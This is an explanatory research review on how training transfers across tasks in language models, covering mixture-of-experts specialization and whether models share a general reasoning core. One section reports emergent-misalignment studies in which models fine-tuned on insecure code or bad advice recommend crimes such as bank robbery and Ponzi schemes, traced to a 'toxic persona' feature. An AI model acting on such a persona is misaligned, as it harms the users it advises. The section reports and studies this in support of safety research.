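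Transfer also depends on the subject of the training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four fields using a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of the measured score. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, by up to 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered it in mathematics by 4 points.

Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles after its instruction training. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. They traced part of the gain to types of reasoning step, such as proposing a hypothesis, that the model learned on puzzles and reused in mathematics. Ordinary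 reinforcement learning made some of these steps rarer, and restoring them added 7 points.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) distinguishes between choosing an approach and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning on artificial tasks gave models a general preference for working with the structure of a problem, and this carried over to mathematics. However, the models still needed practice in mathematics to carry out the steps reliably. A model trained on puzzles might therefore choose a better approach to a geometry problem but still make mistakes in the solution.

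### When bad behavior spreads

Training can also spread unwanted behavior to unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect to features inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each containing either bad code or bad advice in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. All the bad datasets made the model misaligned, and the corresponding good ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways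 to make money.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations from ordinary pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after bad training. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent.

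The most powerful feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave much better. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models the researchers examined from the aligned ones.

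The feature could provide an early warning of misalignment. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This is one of the most direct demonstrations of transfer through a shared representation. Training on one subject raised the activity of a feature during questions on other subjects, and suppressing that feature removed much of the transferred behavior. The suppression result is stronger evidence than the finding that strengthening the feature causes misalignment, since strengthening a feature for villains might do that in any model, however it was trained. However, Wang and colleagues suppressed the feature after training. Showing that the behavior can spread only through such features would require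 suppressing them during training.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models. When they strengthened single features, up to 62% of the answers were misaligned. Suppressing the features returned misaligned models nearly to normal. The pretraining documents most closely connected with these features included many stories about villains and domination.

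Neighboring features can overlap because of superposition, so bad training might also affect unrelated behavior by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addressed this possibility by identifying the persona directions before any bad training and comparing them with random directions. Its results support the view that the training uses persona directions the model already had.

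In these experiments, a disposition spread rather than a skill. GPT-4o could already write like a villain, and the training made it do so more readily. It became willing to recommend a Ponzi scheme without learning anything about finance. The change was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

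Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the reward favored bad answers. A reward carries far less information than a set of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to having a "bad boy" persona.

A disposition can spread this easily because a model can express it in any answer. The habit of starting with "Okay" and then reasoning carefully may spread for the same reason. Skill at geometry is different, because a model that becomes more willing to attempt a proof still needs the circuits to complete it.

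## What expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models shows about modularity

Mixture-of-experts models have visible divisions, unlike most networks, in which researchers have to search for a skill's circuit. Each layer contains several small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Developers like this design because it adds parameters without adding much computation per token. The experts also look like modules. If text about mathematics and physics went to the same experts, and text about law went to others, researchers might be able to tell from the routing alone which skills share parts of the network.

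### How a router divides the work

The router is usually a single matrix W with one row for each expert. For a token with the vector x, it computes a score for every expert and converts the scores into probabilities:

s = Wx

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

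Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. In some models the weight is pᵢ. Others rescale the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1, as in this invented example with four experts and k = 2.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | 0 |

The layer's output is 0.73 times A's output plus 0.27 times B's, and the layer does not run C or D for this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and every layer has its own router and experts.

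Left to itself, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyze a simplified version:

L = Σᵢ (p̄ᵢ − 1/E)²

E is the number of experts, and p̄ᵢ is the average probability of expert i over the tokens in a training batch. With four experts, each should average 0.25. If the averages are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the penalty is 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.05.

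Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts in each layer and selects six of 64 others for each token. The shared experts are supposed to learn what is useful for all text, so that the others can specialize.

### Why routing can mislead

The load-balancing loss is one reason to distrust a map from subjects to experts. If a training batch contains only mathematics, the loss is smallest when the tokens are spread evenly over all the experts, so it discourages the model from developing a mathematics expert. If the batch covers many subjects, each expert can specialize in one without raising the loss. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) use this argument in *RouterInterp* to explain why one subject's tokens often end up scattered over many experts.

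Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They write each token's vector as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξ is specific to that token. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the penalty pushes the router to give μ the same score for every expert, so μ has no effect on routing. In a batch drawn from a single subject, μ would include whatever identifies that subject. They find signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a load-balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without one.

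Routing also covers only part of the network, since every token passes through the same attention heads whichever experts it uses. These shared heads include induction heads, filter heads and the heads that count down to a length, so two tasks could share their most important circuit and still use completely different experts.

*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) tests whether experts do much the same thing by shuffling the rows of one layer's router, so that tokens go to the wrong experts. The model's predictions got worse whichever layer was shuffled, though by different amounts. Shuffling would have had little effect if the experts were interchangeable, so they are not just copies of each other, but the test doesn't show what any of them does.

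### From subjects to syntax

The developers of Mixtral, an influential 2024 model with eight experts per layer, found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts it used, although designers had hoped that experts would divide the work by subject. Other early analyses found that routing mostly followed syntax or the token itself. However, Mixtral may be a poor guide to later models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that its experts specialized so little because of upcycling, which starts all the experts as copies of one trained MLP block.

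Token identity is also less important in deeper layers. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for it in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers. This is expected because the router is a linear function of the token's vector, so it sends similar vectors to similar experts, and by the deeper layers attention has mixed a lot of context into each vector.

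Routing carries information about a text's subject. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a report on a group of Russian language models, counted how often each text used each expert and grouped the texts by these counts. The groups corresponded to subjects such as sports, cooking, biology and programming. But a subject can be identified from the pattern of use across many experts even if no single expert is devoted to it.

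### A few experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the same small group of experts, a "standing committee", receives most of the routing weight in every subject. They studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine fields. For each field, they averaged the routing weights at the last token of the question and listed the experts with the highest averages in each layer.

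The lists for different fields had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.07. The committee consisted of experts that ranked consistently high and were on the list for more than 80% of the fields. It had one to five members per layer, which received 20% to 71% of the routing weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 15% to 44% in OLMoE. DeepSeek has shared experts that are always active, but a committee still formed among its other experts.

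Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" often went to experts in the committee, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning structure and grammar, and that experts outside it supply specialized knowledge.

The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for the overlap. Multiple-choice questions usually end with the same few words, so the last token may have a similar vector whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a model can use almost the same experts in its deep layers to read unrelated prompts, but that the experts diverge as it writes its answers. A committee identified from prompts might therefore be less dominant during a long solution. But Wang, Xu and colleagues also found small committees with ordinary web text in ten languages, so the test format can't fully explain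 them.

They also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they blocked it in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in the last. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, compared with 3% before. They acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison, so the damage may not be specific to the committee or to reasoning.

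### Experts that close brackets

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for specialization narrower than whole subjects. They first tested how well a single neuron's activation indicated whether a token had some property, such as being part of LaTeX code for typesetting mathematics. Across 12 models and 58 properties, neurons inside experts did this better than neurons in dense models, which have one MLP block per layer. The advantage was largest in models that use only a small fraction of their experts for each token.

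This suggests that experts mix unrelated features less than ordinary MLP blocks do. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters. However, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the inputs were already partly sorted.

They then tried to describe whole experts. They measured how strongly an expert affects the residual stream at a token by

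gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

which is the length of the expert's output times its routing weight. A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert had the strongest effect and wrote a one-sentence description of its role. Many descriptions were of narrow operations:

| Expert | Apparent role |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Completing chemical and biological terms such as "glutamine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continuing legal and patent documents |
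| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Naming provinces, counties and districts in Iran |

To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert was expected to activate at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. When the sentence was written for a different expert, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. The researchers measured contributions without removing any experts, so another part of the model might have produced the same word without that expert.

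Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much each expert's output differed from its layer's average. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is partly expected, because broad categories average away small differences. The low scores with 10 clusters are more informative, since an expert devoted to all of biology should have stood out even with so few clusters.

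### Unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues found that a single description usually leaves out most of what an expert does. They used sparse autoencoder features to predict which tokens the router would send to each expert, and took the 20 most predictive features per expert. They then grouped these features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

If an expert handled a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but far from forming a single cluster. For example, one expert responded both to instructions at the start of C programs and to herbs and spices.

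Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. Text about cooking and text about C rarely occur together, so the two tasks seldom interfere with each other.

To test whether this account helps explain routing, they gave a language model examples grouped by feature and had it describe each expert. Another model used each description to judge whether new passages contained tokens routed to that expert. They scored the judgments by F1, which combines the share of positive judgments that were correct with the share of actual positives that the model found.

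| Basis for the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has the strongest effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Examples grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The feature-based method scored about 65% higher than the token lists on gpt-oss-20b. Its F1 of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained, although a judge who always said yes would score only 0.26.

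The middle row shows results for the method of Herbst and colleagues, who had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. Their test was easier because half of the examples were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67, and because the positive examples came from the moments when an expert was most active.

### Different views of the same experts

Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider what each group of researchers measured.

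| Study | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Average routing weight at the end of a question | A few experts lead in every field |
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages in which an expert has its strongest effect | Mostly narrow operations |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict which tokens an expert receives | Many unrelated uses |

All three studies included OLMoE, so differences between models can't be the main explanation. An expert could have its strongest effect when it closes a LaTeX bracket but also process many other tokens, with smaller effects. Consistent with this, Lasy and colleagues found that for 19% of OLMoE's experts, Herbst and colleagues' method produced descriptions so narrow that they scored zero on ordinary examples. Researchers still disagree about whether an expert is a good unit for explaining a model. Herbst and colleagues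 think it is, while the results of Lasy and colleagues suggest that smaller units are necessary.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, support the case for units smaller than experts. In six models, they scored every neuron inside every expert by the size of its contribution to the output on text about mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects, then kept the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

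The neurons that were important for only one subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16% of the experts held 83% of the neurons that were important only for a given subject. Those experts received 40% of the routing on text about that subject and 14% on other text. This explains how routing can reveal a text's subject even though few experts serve only one.

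The format of the text also affected which neurons were important. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same subject shared only about 35% of their important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Someone who compared mathematics problems with multiple-choice questions about law could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference in reasoning.

### Removing experts and neurons

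If specialization is real, removing the parts important for one subject should lower performance on that subject most. Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for code, and scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing the neurons for mathematics reduced scores on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, to about 1% or less, including in a model that had scored 97%. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered no test score by more than 16 percentage points.

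However, Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. The sets of removed neurons also included some important for several subjects, so removing the code neurons might also have made the model unable to write mathematics, or even ordinary sentences. Scoring each damaged model on every subject would give the specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured in dense models.

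Removing whole experts can affect some abilities more than others. Lasy and colleagues cite one study in which a model lost half its experts but kept most of its ability to write code, and another in which removing a few experts stopped a model from refusing unsafe requests. When Zhou and colleagues removed half the experts from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it kept only 67% of its original performance on question answering but did better on writing code and solutions. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but don't show that it does nothing else.

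Experts show a clearer pattern of specialization by language than by subject. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that experts in early and late layers specialize by language, while those in the middle layers serve many languages. This matches the three-stage account of multilingual models, in which the middle layers work with shared concepts. The researchers also steered the routers to send text in other languages to the middle-layer experts that English text would use, which consistently improved performance in those languages.

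This result goes beyond showing that languages use some of the same experts. The model had useful experts for English that it was not fully using for other languages, and changing the routing made it use them more for those languages. This is similar to the failures in which numbers written as words never properly reach the addition circuit. Because the steering took place after training, it shows that sharing experts can improve performance in other languages, but it doesn't show that sharing explains how much a language gained from training on English.

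### Specialization as a training choice

Developers can make experts more or less specialized. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which balancing expert use within small batches led models to use the same experts for every topic, while balancing it over larger batches preserved specialization. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* describes an additional training objective that made routing differ more between subjects.

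Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared two kinds of router in small models with 256 experts per layer. With the same training method, both led to nearly the same degree of specialization. About half of it was syntactic rather than related to meaning. Instead of pushing every expert toward equal use, their balancing loss penalized only experts that fell below a minimum share of the routing or rose above a maximum:

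L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, f_min − fᵢ)² + max(0, fᵢ − f_max)²]

If the router used all experts equally, each would have an average routing probability of 0.39%. The limits on this probability were 0.05% and 0.40%. The router almost never used 30% to 32% of the experts in earlier versions, compared with at most 6% under these limits.

The boundaries between experts depend partly on how developers balance the load among them. We therefore can't infer how similar the reasoning in law and mathematics is from whether a model gives them separate experts or spreads both across all its experts.

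### More experts, more memory

Another way to find out what experts contribute is to add more and see which abilities improve. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mixture of Parrots*, with models that used two experts per token. Adding experts increases a model's total parameters but not its active parameters (the ones it uses for a given token), whereas making the model wider, with longer vectors in the residual stream, increases both.

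In one task, models had to memorize a phone book of invented names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total number of parameters, and a model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a new network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, while making the model wider helped consistently.

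Jelassi and colleagues also proved that, below a certain width, a one-layer model cannot tell whether two points are connected by a path of two steps, however many experts it has. Its attention heads can't bring enough information to the last position, and the experts act only after the heads, so the result holds whatever the model computes from that point on.

To memorize n random examples, each a sequence of m-dimensional vectors, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, all of them active. A mixture of experts can do it with roughly √(nm) active parameters, because each expert stores only part of the list. For a million examples and 100 dimensions, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

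The same pattern appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions depended mainly on total parameters, while scores on common sense and mathematics depended more on active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models above a certain size also had a larger gap between their scores on mathematics problems they had trained on and their scores on new ones, which suggests more memorization.

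These results don't mean that mixture-of-experts models reason badly. When Jelassi and colleagues compared models that predicted text equally well, the mixture-of-experts models reasoned about as well as the dense ones and answered factual questions better. The models were also small by current standards. A wider model does more computation per token, and its attention heads, residual stream and experts are all larger, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters for reasoning.

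### Which skills could transfer widely

Every token uses the attention heads, the residual stream and any shared experts, and many tokens use the standing committee. Training that improves these parts could affect almost any task. The skills most likely to depend on them are general ways of handling text, such as copying, finding a matching item and keeping track of structure. The experiments with cellular automata are consistent with this, since resetting the attention weights removed more of the benefit for later text than resetting the MLP weights.

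Facts and narrow operations probably depend more on neurons that activate on few tokens. Training on Iranian geography may improve an expert used for naming districts but should do little for geometry proofs. Even when two tasks, such as C programming and writing recipes, use the same expert, training on one may not improve the other if they depend on different neurons within it.

Later training seems to work mostly with the neurons that pretraining has already made important. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive stages of training. Of the stages after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning changed the rankings most, but the rankings before and after it still had a median correlation of 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in a model called Instella. Preference training and the stages after it hardly changed the rankings. A neuron can keep its rank and still compute something slightly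 different, so skills can improve even when the rankings stay nearly the same.

None of these studies trained a model on one subject and traced an improvement in another to particular experts. Researchers could train a model on mathematics with its attention heads and committee experts held fixed, alongside the usual control, to test whether an improvement in physics depends on changes to those components. They would also need to record the routing, because the model could improve at physics just by sending more physics tokens to experts that were already good at mathematics.

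## Judging whether shared parts amount to a general reasoning core

If a model has a general reasoning core, most kinds of reasoning should use and need it. Removing the core should leave the model able to do tasks that involve little reasoning, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and improving it should improve reasoning in many subjects at once. A previous-token head helps with solving equations, but it isn't a reasoning core because it also helps with almost everything else a language model does. The table compares the predictions for a reasoning core with those of the other two pictures.

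| Test | Core | Kit of tools | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that use the same parts | Nearly all reasoning tasks | A different selection for each tool, often from several fields | Tasks in the same field |
| Tasks that get worse without the parts | Reasoning in every field | Those that use the tool | Those in one field |
| Harm to tasks without reasoning | Little | Depends on the tool | Little |
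| Tasks that benefit when the parts improve | Reasoning in most fields | Those that the tool was holding back | Those in one field |

### Forty-six tasks in six models

The broadest evidence on use and removal comes from Han and colleagues, who compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, such as forming the plurals of invented words, and 20 tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and code. Nine concerned the physical world, such as whether an object floats, and nine concerned people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

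Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail and had different answers. The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1% for each task. This gave 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. The Jaccard overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

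They then tested whether one task's neurons affected accuracy on another task. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other version of the same problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
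|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference between the last two columns was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups. It put arithmetic, logic and code together, separate from physical and social reasoning.

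These results count against a single core, at least among the highest-scoring MLP neurons. If every reasoning task relied on a core, its neurons would be in the set for arithmetic, and replacing that set should have badly damaged social reasoning too. The published averages also imply that reasoning tasks from different domains overlapped by about 4.4%, excluding the language tasks. A core shared by all the reasoning tasks could therefore make up at most about 8% of each task's set.

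The results do leave room for a smaller core that serves arithmetic, logic and code.

### Whether the domains reflect reasoning

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the tasks. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, but the effect was much weaker and mostly disappeared without the language tasks.

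So the prompts alone don't produce the four groups. However, attribution patching measures how a model responds to the difference between two prompts, and GPT-2 hardly responded to that difference. A better control would be a model that understands the prompts well but can't solve the problems.

The researchers also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best of these groupings used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence). It matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping based on neurons, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Belonging to the same domain still predicted a higher overlap after the researchers adjusted for sentence similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they adjusted for cruder measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part of the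 pattern.

Similar formatting could also contribute to the overlap in neurons, because seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two solved examples. But it can't explain all of the overlap, since arithmetic problems written in symbols and in words also shared many neurons.

### How large an overlap of 3% is

The sets of neurons for tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0%, about 60 times as much as chance would produce. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by only 0.05%.

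Part of this excess arises because the most important neurons for all three reasoning domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers. If each task's neurons were picked at random from the same tenth of the network, each set would contain 1% of that tenth, and the expected overlap would rise to 0.5%. To reach 3.0% this way, the neurons would all have to come from the same region containing less than 2% of the network's neurons, or about one layer of a 64-layer model. The real neurons were more spread out than that, so their position does not explain all of the overlap.

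The shared neurons may not do any reasoning. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token, just before the answer, so some of them might help produce short answers of any kind.

The contrast between domains also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
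| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Removal becomes less specific in the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% of neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 points on others.

In the smallest model, a task's 1,311 neurons are spread over only 40 MLP blocks, so a single block can easily contain important neurons for all four domains. This helps explain why removing one task's large components harms other tasks about as much as it harms that task, even though the domains are separate at the level of neurons.

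### Where a core could escape this test

A core could consist largely of attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not score. Filter heads, for instance, can find items that meet a given condition, whether the condition is of one kind or another, and several reasoning domains might use them. They would still have to pass the other tests, since a head that also serves grammar or copying handles text in general rather than reasoning specifically.

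Attribution patching also misses any part that behaves identically on both versions of a problem, because it gives that part a score of zero. Such parts could include a mechanism that recognizes 86 + 15 as addition, or one that keeps track of which step comes next.

The replacement values also exaggerate how much a model depends on the neurons, because they push it toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the values of the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting them to their averages lowered those scores by 8.0. Using the averages lowered scores in other domains by 0.6 points, so the effect was still mostly limited to formal tasks, but the model could do most of those tasks without useful information from these neurons.

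Finally, the tasks required short answers, so they were unlikely to reveal any core that guides a long written solution, for example by determining when to check a result.

### Little sharing even among grammar tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) got a less clear-cut result with circuits made of edges between components. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks concerned the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five others required facts or reasoning, such as naming a capital or tracking which object is in which box.

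The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form. It was 0.11 between two tasks of the other kind, and also 0.11 between one task of each kind. So neither group had a clear common core. Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, which the researchers call an MLP backbone. Excluding the edges common to all the circuits lowered the overall median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Running one task's circuit on another task separated the groups a little better. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between tasks that required facts or reasoning, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks from different groups. Even 0.14 is far too low for a circuit that performs most of the reasoning.

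Circuits for closely related tasks overlapped more. Overlap averaged 0.27 among the circuits for indirect objects, colored objects and box contents, and was 0.43 between those for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues likewise found common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). Part of the contrast with Han and colleagues' results may therefore come from the choice of tasks, since a domain with nine kinds of arithmetic problem will look more unified than one that combines tasks about capitals and box contents.

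### The brain's multiple-demand network

The multiple-demand network, a set of mostly frontal and parietal brain regions, is the nearest thing people have to a reasoning core. It becomes more active as spatial, verbal or mathematical tasks get harder. It supports working memory and attention, and neuroscientists have linked it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

But the human brain uses other networks for language, for the thoughts of other people (theory of mind) and for physical events. Han and colleagues based their four domains on this division and conclude that language models have developed a similar one. Since brains and models learn in very different ways, Han and colleagues suggest that separation may be a general feature of intelligent systems, perhaps because it stops different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other. They did not scan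 people doing these tasks, and they acknowledge that there is no brain data for many of them. Even a perfect match would support a core for formal reasoning alongside several specialized circuits.

They also did not vary task difficulty, although the multiple-demand network is defined by its stronger response to harder tasks. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) came closer in *The LLM Language Network*. They looked for units (single dimensions of the residual stream after a given layer) that were more active on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic. Setting the top 1% of these units to zero reduced performance more on harder mathematics questions in only 3 of 10 models. A similar search for theory-of-mind units succeeded in 4 of 10, whereas language units appeared in every model.

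*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 11 language models. On three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic units did more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units, as one would expect if the arithmetic units were part of a general core. However, on a mathematics test, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active ones. The method therefore doesn't reliably find the units a task needs.

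Hanna and colleagues suggest that this happens because some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation therefore tends to select these neurons, and setting them to zero can damage the model's abilities in general.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make neighboring units respond similarly. Separate regions then appeared for language, difficult mathematics and theory of mind. As Han and colleagues point out, the experiment did not test whether these regions overlap or whether the model needs them for the reasoning tasks.

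Researchers can also build the separation into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied each layer of a trained model four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They trained each expert on about 3,000 examples labeled by kind of thinking, then trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. The model did at least as well as comparable models without this specialization.

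A model can therefore reason well with separate experts, at least at the sizes tested (up to 3 billion parameters). But all four experts began as copies of the same layer, so each could have kept its own copy of any general machinery. Good performance after the split therefore doesn't show that the original model had no general reasoning core.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. People's marks in different school subjects are correlated in a similar way, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explained this. A reasoning core that is better in some models than in others might likewise explain the pattern in benchmark scores.

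In 1916, another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that such correlations don't require a general ability. In his sampling theory, a mind contains many independent parts, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 100 parts, and a score is the sum of the 50 parts that a test uses. Two tests will share about 25 parts, and

correlation = shared parts / √(parts in test 1 × parts in test 2) = 25/50 = 0.5

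More generally, if the tests use fractions p and q of all the parts, their scores correlate at about √(pq). Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain a set of correlations, would find one large factor. It would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation in scores, even though no part is common to all the tests except by chance.

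Thomson's theory fits the picture of a kit of shared parts, but the samples in language models look too small for it to explain the correlations alone. Based on the overlaps Han and colleagues measured, two tasks share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. If those neurons varied independently from model to model, scores on the two tasks would correlate at only 0.23 and 0.06. This calculation is only illustrative, because neurons in separately trained models don't correspond one to one.

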